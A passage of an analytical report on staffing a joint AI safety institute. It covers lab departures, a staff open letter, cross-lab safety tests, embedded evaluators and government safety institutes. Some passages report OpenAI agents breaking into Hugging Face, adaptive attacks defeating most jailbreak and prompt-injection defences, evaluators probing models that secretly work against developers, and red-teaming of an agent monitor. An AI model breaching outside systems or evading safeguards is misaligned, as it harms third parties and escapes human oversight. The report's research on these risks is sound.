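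Researchers' job moves are probably better evidence of what they want than their public statements, because changing jobs is a bigger commitment than posting on social media. Leike and Schulman both wanted to work on alignment and chose another frontier lab. Schulman said a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving, and he left Anthropic within about six months. The other three went elsewhere, which shows that a lab's models and computing power aren't enough to keep everyone. None of the five could have chosen a well-funded joint laboratory, because none existed.

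Researchers who publicly explain why they left are also a selected group. A researcher who leaves because she is tired, wants more money or has a sick parent has little reason to write about it, and reporters have little reason to cover it. Suppose 100 safety researchers leave, 20 of them over the dangers of AI. If 10 of those 20 publish their reasons and only 4 of the other 80 do, danger will account for 71 per cent of the public explanations, even though it drove only 20 per cent of the departures.

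Researchers who stay at their labs are even less visible. Someone who considers a post at a non-profit and decides against it rarely tells anyone outside her family. The public record therefore doesn't show whether there is one such person for each researcher like Engels, or 50.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter released on 28 July 2026, was the largest public expression of concern by lab staff. It came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter warned that companies could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

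The copy that akrolsmir saved that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The last column of the table comes from slightly later counts by Andrew Trask, who compared them with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Trask's figures.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list | Rough share of the employer's staff |
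|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not given |

The Google percentage is especially rough because Trask seems to have divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at Google DeepMind alone. The list also includes recruiters, salespeople and a network engineer, so its total is not a count of safety researchers.

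The signatories include many of the labs' strongest researchers. Among them are Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. The heads of several safety programmes also signed, including Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

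Their signatures show that concern reaches the top of rival companies. However, the signatories were making a request to the government, and none of them promised to do anything themselves. They also disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

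Signing was also easy for many of them. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The higher signing rate at Anthropic could mean that its staff were more worried, or that they felt safer signing something their chief executive had signed.

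A signature that did not put the signer's job at risk is only weak evidence of willingness to move, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 per cent of safety researchers would accept a two-year post at a joint institute, and that 90 per cent of those willing and 60 per cent of those unwilling signed. The chance that a given signer would go is then about 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for safety researchers overall. If signing had put jobs at risk, so that only 10 per cent of the unwilling had signed, the chance would be 50 per cent.

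The 70 comments that signatories made public don't settle the matter either. None of the commenters offered to work for a shared body. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, came closest, wanting a consortium of scientists, engineers and government leaders to decide on safeguards. But the signatories were explaining why they supported a government effort to pace AI, so they had no particular reason to discuss their own careers.

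Engels, Chughtai and Coxon had all signed before they left their labs, but three departures among 867 named signatories are too few to suggest that signatories go on to act. At 10 per cent annual turnover, the average for American corporations in MCC's day, about 11 of the 867 would have left by mid-September for ordinary reasons.

A recruiter for a joint institute could still use the list to decide whom to approach first. Olah and Dragan have already put their names to the same concern, and either might attract others. But to find out whether they would join, the recruiter would have to offer them a particular post, specifying the pay, colleagues and access to models.

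## What rival AI labs have contributed to joint safety work so far

Rival labs have worked together on safety several times since 2023, and the staff time they gave is some indication of how much they might give a joint institute. Labs rarely publish how many hours their researchers spend on such projects, so any ranking has to rely on how much work each project seems to have required. By that measure, the largest contribution was probably the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in the summer of 2025.

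### Testing a rival's models

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models through an API, with some safeguards switched off, and released their findings together in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a tendency to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In a test for factual errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

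Anthropic's report lists eight authors, including Samuel Bowman, a senior alignment researcher, and Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking the defences of machine-learning systems. If all eight had worked on the tests full-time for three weeks, Anthropic would have given 24 weeks of research time. Lending one person for two years would take more than four times as much.

The tests also required few of the commitments that a joint institute would. The researchers stayed at their own companies, chose their own tests and reported to their usual managers. Neither company had to explain how it trained its models.

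At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that this was unrelated to the safety tests, and Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The two companies could evidently cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute, at least on a project this small.

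OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models again in 2026, this time under a legally binding contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep any data from the tests. The contract would not have covered unreleased models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese financial news item from 华尔街见闻. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk went further in September 2026, proposing that labs test one another's models before release.

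It is unclear what became of the contract. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped it after reaching the contract stage, while Mint described the negotiations as still under way. 华尔街见闻 places the talks earlier in the year, which makes a collapse plausible, but Ehsan wrote for an investment site and seems to be the only source reporting one. Either way, the companies had difficulty concluding a contract that required no one to share secrets or change employers, even though they had done much the same thing a year before.

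### Papers written across labs

Some researchers at rival labs have run experiments together. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr of OpenAI, Carlini of Anthropic, Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind and 11 others tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules or its user. Most of the defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

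This was joint research of the kind an institute might do, and it had a clear result. It was also unusually easy for the labs to allow, because the team attacked other people's published methods and didn't have to describe any unreleased model. Personal ties may have mattered more than any agreement between companies, since Nasr and Carlini had both worked at Google DeepMind before moving to rival labs. If so, the job changes that make labs nervous about lending people also create the friendships that lead to joint work.

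The July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues on monitoring chains of thought involved more senior people but probably took less of their time. Its three senior authors were Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Evan Hubinger and Anca Dragan, who lead safety work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were also among the 41 authors. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known scientists in AI, endorsed it.

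The paper reports no new experiments. If each of the 22 authors from the three leading labs had spent three days on it, they would have contributed 66 working days, about three months of one person's time. Some probably spent weeks on it and others an afternoon. The labs' most senior people contributed, but the first authors, who led the project, worked outside the labs at the time.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers measure how easily people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model. Developers have done some of this. In December 2025, Baker and other OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposes ways to measure monitorability. OpenAI was already studying the subject, so it might have done this work anyway.

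The paper's recommendations were not binding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the paper, but 14 months later the company's Astra model reportedly used a technique that left less of its thinking visible. He may have thought that the gain in capability justified the loss, or that OpenAI could monitor the model in other ways. In either case, the company could make that choice without consulting the paper's other authors. Balesni later tried to get several labs to agree on a limit, but they had not done so when OpenAI dismissed him.

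### The Frontier Model Forum and its safety fund

The Frontier Model Forum is the labs' longest-running joint body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members send specialists to workshops and working groups to compare methods of testing models and managing dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

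The Forum has lasted far longer than the tests or the papers, but it needs much less from any one researcher. A safety lead can attend a workshop and go back to work the next day. The Forum's permanent staff run its programme, and its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rather than from a member's research team. The Forum mostly produces reports and shared practices, which the labs can use without building anything together.

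The Forum's members have funded research outside their labs. In October 2023, the four founders and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, especially those developing ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The fund can pay for work that no lab would do alone, and university researchers often have the skills to do it.

However, $10 million is about one-sixth of what it would cost Ines's lab to release her for two years in the earlier example. It would cover about two months of the pay that Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke. A lab would prefer giving money on this scale to releasing a researcher, because it knows its share of the grant and keeps all its researchers. The fund is good evidence that rival labs will pay for safety research together, but weak evidence that they would staff it.

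### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for one in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted the US government to oversee the body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, despite a continuing dispute over how antitrust law applies to such cooperation.

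The tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would mainly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its powers over companies that break its rules are still undecided.

The proposed authority is modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA hires its own examiners, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. If the labs copied FINRA's staffing, the authority would employ permanent examiners and consult lab researchers through committees. The companies might lend senior researchers for a few days to help write the standards, and they would have good reason to choose capable people, because badly written standards could delay their products.

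It is still unclear who would staff or lead the authority. Stan writes that the companies' working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. The Information files its report under names that include Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI; and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Being listed there doesn't establish that any of them is a candidate. Of the four, only Christiano is known mainly for research on AI safety.

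OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so claims that they have already formally launched it seem premature. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* concerns a separate project, Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems.

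### How embedded evaluators work

The labs have moved faster on hosting embedded evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, while AI labs invite their evaluators and negotiate what they may see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company lets evaluators examine evidence in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on its safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, which avoids the bias that Ines's unvested shares would create.

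Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, close to an employee's level of access in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee.

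METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may tell the public that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

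SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a trial review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the investigation, the evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. They can also question the people who did the work.

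| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after the main training is over |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find and fix problems |

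Apollo's access includes some unreleased models, records of suspicious behaviour, and records of how OpenAI responded. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and share their findings mainly with its staff, though the company also plans to publish what it learns. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and expects longer embedded projects to follow.

METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research each spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and that they found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that capable people from outside the labs can contribute quickly if they have access. It doesn't prove that they are better than OpenAI's researchers, who may have found other weaknesses themselves.

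Lab staff still have to explain their systems to evaluators. If each of METR's six people at Anthropic needed an hour of an employee's time every working day, that would total 30 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Anthropic could spread those hours over many people, so they would barely affect any one researcher's projects. However, Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI suggests that the work can carry personal risks.

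### Whether evaluators can replace a shared lab

Embedded evaluators avoid several of the problems that make a joint institute hard to staff. A lab keeps its own researchers near its newest models, so taking part barely slows it in the race with its rivals. The evaluator supplies the staff, so the lab can't assign its weaker employees. Evaluators who work at more than one lab can also notice differences that no lab's own staff would see. METR, for example, now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

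An evaluator in that position could be well suited to study which training pressures make a model's reasoning less honest, a question Korbak and colleagues raised. METR could compare how the two companies' models changed during training and look for a common cause. But both companies would have to disclose enough about their methods, and METR could publish only what remained after redaction. If Anthropic's researchers had already solved a problem that METR found at OpenAI, METR might be unable to pass on the solution, whereas a joint institute could include permission to share such methods in its founding agreement.

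Most of the evaluators also look for problems rather than solve them. Apollo can tell OpenAI that a model hides its intentions, but OpenAI still has to work out how to train a model that doesn't. Goodfire is the main exception, since its researchers will help debug models during training. Every lab benefits if they find a general method and publish it, but a method that depends on details OpenAI keeps secret mostly benefits OpenAI.

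The labs' control over their relationships with evaluators is a further limit. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters later reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations. Both companies still choose who assesses them, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked.

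Payment can add to that pressure. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is discussing trials in which non-profits would use their own funding. This would remove the fee, but the lab would still control access.

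Embedded evaluation can do much of the testing and verification proposed for a shared body. It is a poor substitute for joint research into new alignment methods, because the people who know most about training the latest models stay at separate companies and still can't discuss their work with one another. Evaluators could therefore reasonably satisfy a government that wanted each lab checked, but not one that wanted the labs' best scientists to solve a problem together.

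Hiring by outside evaluators could make a joint institute harder to staff. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each of them wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. A joint institute would try to recruit the same technically skilled outsiders if the labs refused to lend their own staff. Josh Engels, for example, chose METR when he left Google DeepMind.

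### Whether a lab has lent a senior researcher full-time

No lab in the collaborations described here placed a senior researcher full-time in a research body shared with rivals. Strong researchers contributed to the tests and papers but kept working for their own labs. The Frontier Model Forum has permanent staff, but it coordinates its members' work and has no research laboratory for their scientists to join. The Standards Authority had not begun work when the companies' plans became public, and its tasks would not include a research programme.

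That conclusion is based on the most prominent collaborations, not on a systematic search of company announcements, staff lists and researchers' job histories. A lab might have lent a researcher without announcing it, and the only public trace could be a second affiliation on a paper. Researchers who resigned to join outside organizations don't count as loans, because their labs did not send them. Loans to government institutes are a separate matter, because governments don't compete with the labs.

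## Hiring and secondment at government AI safety institutes

The best-known lab researchers at the British and American institutes had left their labs and were not on loan, although one might expect labs to lend people to governments more readily than to one another.

Only a secondment shows that a lab agreed to release someone. Moves from institutes to labs and non-profits show how well a public employer keeps good people. The table lists people whose moves are public. Institutes rarely announce hires and departures, so the true numbers must be higher.

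| Kind of move | UK AISI | CAISI and its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Institute hires former lab staff | Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung in senior posts, plus an unknown number of others | Paul Christiano in 2024, Collin Burns for a few days in 2026 |
| Lab lends an employee | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Institute staff leave for a lab or non-profit | Tomek Korbak to OpenAI, Irving and at least two colleagues to a new non-profit | Elizabeth Kelly to Anthropic |

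Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute three years after he left OpenAI, so no lab released him for the job. Kelly, the institute's first director, worked on policy rather than research. Korbak is a joint first author of the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought.

### How UK AISI recruited below lab pay

The investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to build what became UK AISI. He recalled in a UK AISI post (2024) that the government department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher at the time. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and in 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which is probably a bit low because the institute also has policy and operations teams.

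Some of the senior staff had led teams at frontier labs. Leung, the chief technology officer, ran OpenAI's governance team. Irving, who joined as a research director in April 2024 and became chief scientist, had led safety teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. He would count as one of the strongest researchers if researchers are judged by what they lead. The institute also advertises that its technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but it doesn't say how many.

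These people took large pay cuts. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement that closed in June 2026, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 a year for most recruits. The advertised job was expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000, with more for exceptional candidates. At the top level, the £145,000 consists of £71,525 in base salary and a £73,475 "technical allowance". The institute also makes a pension contribution of about 29 per cent of base salary.

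The New York Times converts £145,000 to about $195,000, less than a twelfth of the $2.5 million that Ines earns in the earlier example. If she resigned and spent two years at the top of this scale, she would give up about $4.6 million, not counting equity that would have vested later. The newspaper reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time there a "tour of duty". It doesn't say how many had received such an offer.

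The institute can offer researchers several things that a single lab can't. They test unreleased models from competing companies, and the advertisement mentions access to reasoning traces from multiple labs, whereas an OpenAI researcher would not normally see Anthropic's. They also have priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing, shared with other users. The advertisement promises freedom from product pressure, chances to publish, and direct contact with the prime minister's office. The promise of direct contact is credible because Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

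In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he consulted about the move thought UK AISI was the better choice. He also felt uneasy at the labs because safety work there helps speed up AI as well as making it safer. The institute published his essay to attract recruits, so it was unlikely to dwell on the drawbacks. But he had already taken the job, so his account is better evidence than a survey answer.

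UK AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if labs outline their safety methods but withhold the details of training. That level of access would be enough for a lot of evaluation, but not for much research on training.

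### Irving's departure and the launch of Sequent

In June 2026, Irving and colleagues from UK AISI's alignment team launched a non-profit research organization called Sequent with staff from Timaeus, a smaller alignment group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the launch in his newsletter on 15 June (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later, Irving announced that the organization was being renamed Resolution because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent.

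Sequent's launch announcement names three founders from the institute: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. It says that more of the alignment team were joining but does not give a number. Three people are less than 3 per cent of UK AISI's technical staff, but that figure understates the loss because one of them was the chief scientist and advised most of the institute's research teams.

Irving gave family reasons for leaving. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, that UK AISI had been his favourite job to date, and that he would stay on as an adviser. He had been in the post for about two years, which is roughly the length of a SEMATECH assignment and normal for an employer that recruits people for tours of duty. Several colleagues left with him, which his family's move doesn't explain.

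The organization's plans suggest part of the answer. Its founders want to find principled reasons, based on theory as well as experiments, to expect an AI system to stay aligned in untested situations. They think no single approach is likely to work, so they want to pursue many at once, with 40 to 80 staff within two years and heavy use of AI to automate the research. UK AISI would have found it hard to put that many people on alignment theory because it spreads its staff across cyber misuse, biological risks, human influence and other subjects.

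The non-profit Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. UK AISI's budget is £66 million a year, or about $89 million at The New York Times' exchange rate. Resolution pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though it won't match the equity at frontier labs. A public institute with a fixed pay scale therefore has to compete for staff with well-funded non-profits as well as the labs.

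The founders considered joining a lab but decided against it. They thought that most safety research at labs had narrowed to a few approaches, and that urgent work would draw them away from their own. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proved harder than hoped. "We might need to yell," they wrote. A joint institute could protect long-term projects from its members' deadlines. It would have more trouble protecting its researchers' freedom to speak out if the companies they might criticize funded it and appointed its board.

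When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most technical safety work fitted better inside an AI company, because of its models and scale. His time in government changed his mind, and by 2026 he considered that view a mistake, which he blamed partly on his "AI lab blinders". He still thought some work was easiest inside a lab, such as research that needs full access to the newest models. A lab considering a secondment could reasonably worry that its researcher would come to the same view. In the example of Ines, raising her chance of not returning from 20 to 50 per cent would add $9 million to the release cost.

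### CAISI's budget and short-lived directors

The American institute has always been smaller. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding in October 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

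Congress gave the US institute $10 million again for 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the institute's funds that year at about $15 million by including part of a government loan. The IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees and leave almost nothing for computing.

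Salaries probably aren't the main reason the American centre and UK AISI differ in size. According to the IFP, the highest ordinary federal grade tops out at $195,200, almost exactly the top of UK AISI's pay scale, and the American centre can pay senior people more under special rules. The IFP thinks the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, which is close to what UK AISI already gets.

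The centre also recruits from a narrower pool because its employees must be US citizens, whereas UK AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that it was hard to attract experts who could earn far more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He too wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty".

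Three months earlier, the government had turned away Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department had chosen to lead the centre. Burns had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. Accounts differ mainly on whether he had properly started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes him as the director and says the administration pushed him out after four days.

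The White House had Burns removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Researchers who give up unvested equity for a public post take a serious risk if they can lose the post within a week, and Burns's case will have made that risk obvious to others at Anthropic.

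His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and did not come from a lab. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Mills that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not named one by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, was still filling in. UK AISI also has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, but he has held the post since autumn 2025.

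ABC News also reports that the centre has lost staff, without saying how many, and has stopped publishing its research. It therefore no longer offers scientists the chance to publish, which is one of the things they will accept lower pay for. On 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. CyberScoop reports that NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office in 2025, but that figure covers far more than AI, so it can't be used to estimate the centre's losses.

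### Which American exchange routes exclude lab employees

The best-known exchange programme would not allow an AI lab to lend staff to CAISI, even if the lab wanted to. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow staff for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, but only from state or local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain kinds of non-profit. Companies don't qualify, including Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation but still operates for profit.

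The IFP suggests using these assignments as a stopgap to expand the centre's staff. The centre could use them to bring in professors, and perhaps people from a qualifying non-profit, but Ines would first have to leave her lab and work for an eligible organization.

| Route into the US government | Open to someone who still works for a lab? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | Excludes for-profit companies |
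| Information Technology Exchange Program | No longer | Congress let the authority lapse in 2007 |
| Defense Department talent exchange | Yes | Only for posts in that department |
| Special government employee | Yes | 130 days a year, and no work on matters affecting her lab |
| Ordinary federal job, on leave from the lab | Possibly | No work on matters affecting her lab |
| Guest researcher at NIST | Yes, if NIST and the lab agree | Not a federal post, so access depends on the agreement |

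The last route looks the most promising for a secondment. US law lets federal laboratories accept personnel from companies under cooperative research agreements, and NIST has hosted industrial researchers for about a century. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025) lists guest researcher arrangements among the ways to work with the centre. So the law would probably let a lab lend Ines to help develop general methods, such as ways to measure whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent.

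Letting Ines, a guest from Anthropic, test models would be much harder. CAISSI examines unreleased systems that competing labs share voluntarily, and OpenAI might stop sharing its systems if she could see them. Ines could avoid Anthropic's model because of the conflict of interest and other labs' models because of trade secrets, but then she would have few frontier models left to work on.

### The agreement between UK AISI and Google DeepMind

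UK AISI and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding on research in December 2025. It is the closest thing to a joint research programme between a frontier lab and a government institute, so it is a natural place to look for researchers moving between the two.

UK AISI and Google DeepMind each announced their partnership as an exchange of information and work, and neither announcement mentions a secondment, a dual appointment or any other transfer of staff. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams. The lab's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds technical discussions and access to its proprietary models.

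When UK AISI announced its partnership with the US institute in April 2024, it listed "expert talent transfers" among the aims. In September 2025 the two governments again promised to exchange talent between the institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. If the agreement with Google DeepMind had included something similar, at least one side would probably have advertised it. The memorandum could still allow for staff visits or loans that the announcements left out.

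The research topics also made it easy for staff to stay at their own organizations. Google DeepMind and UK AISI planned to study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, how AI might affect jobs, and how it can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions. Researchers can do much of this by sharing data and meeting regularly. Both organizations have offices in London, so a Google DeepMind researcher could spend an afternoon with UK AISI's team without a secondment.

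### Why secondees from labs are hard to find

UK AISI accepts secondees. Its job advertisement says benefits may differ for people who join through arrangements such as secondments, but it doesn't say where those people come from, and they could be civil servants or academics. None of the public statements from UK AISI, NIST and Google DeepMind described here names a researcher on loan from a frontier lab.

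A few announcements and recruitment pages are weak evidence that no lab has ever lent anyone to an institute. Institutes have no particular reason to publicize a junior secondee or a three-month visit, and some of their work is secret. Staff lists, secondment contracts and responses to freedom of information requests would be stronger evidence.

If secondments really are rare, the reason may lie with the institutes rather than the labs. An institute that tests companies' models has to look independent of them, which is hard if one of its testers expects to return to a lab. Hogarth dealt with a similar conflict by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined, but a secondee could only remove the conflict by resigning from the lab. An institute might therefore turn down an excellent secondee whom a lab was happy to release, and outsiders would see only that no secondee had arrived.

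### What a rival-run institute could expect

UK AISI's hiring suggests that a joint institute could recruit some senior researchers from frontier labs at a small fraction of their lab pay. A recruiter who assumed that everyone would require pay like Meta's reported offers would give up too early. However, these moves don't show whether the labs would have agreed to lend the same people for two years and take them back.

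Part of the institute's appeal came from its place in government. Irving said in 2026 that UK AISI's work is sometimes good because the institute belongs to the government, and sometimes because it is an independent organization full of talented people. An institute run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could gather talented people, but it would not advise the prime minister, and many researchers would doubt its independence.

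Labs may also be less open with a joint institute run by rivals than with a public one. They give UK AISI unreleased models partly because its staff don't build competing products. At a joint institute, Anthropic would have to show its unreleased models to people who might be back at OpenAI within two years. But the joint institute's staff would already know how their own labs train models, which UK AISI reportedly isn't told. They could use that knowledge only if the member labs agreed to share it.

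The American record shows the risk of depending on a government's goodwill. The White House reportedly rejected Burns because of where he used to work. Private ownership would not remove the problem, because any candidate for director of a joint institute who came from a leading lab would come from a competitor of the other members, and any of those members might object for the same reason.

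## How CERN, ITER and EMBL are staffed

CERN, ITER and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) recruit for many governments, whereas UK AISI and its American counterpart each recruit for one. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and EMBL does biology research at six sites across Europe.

The table shows who works at CERN, ITER and EMBL. The CERN and ITER numbers are for the end of 2025 and come from CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) and the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026).

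| Group | Number | Employer | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN staff | 2,575 full-time equivalents | CERN | 35% on limited contracts, the rest indefinite |
| CERN fellows and graduates | 1,235 | CERN | Up to about three years |
| CERN users | 12,639 | Universities and other laboratories | Up to the home institute |
| ITER staff | 1,092, including 5 on secondment | ITER, for all but the secondees | Renewable fixed terms |
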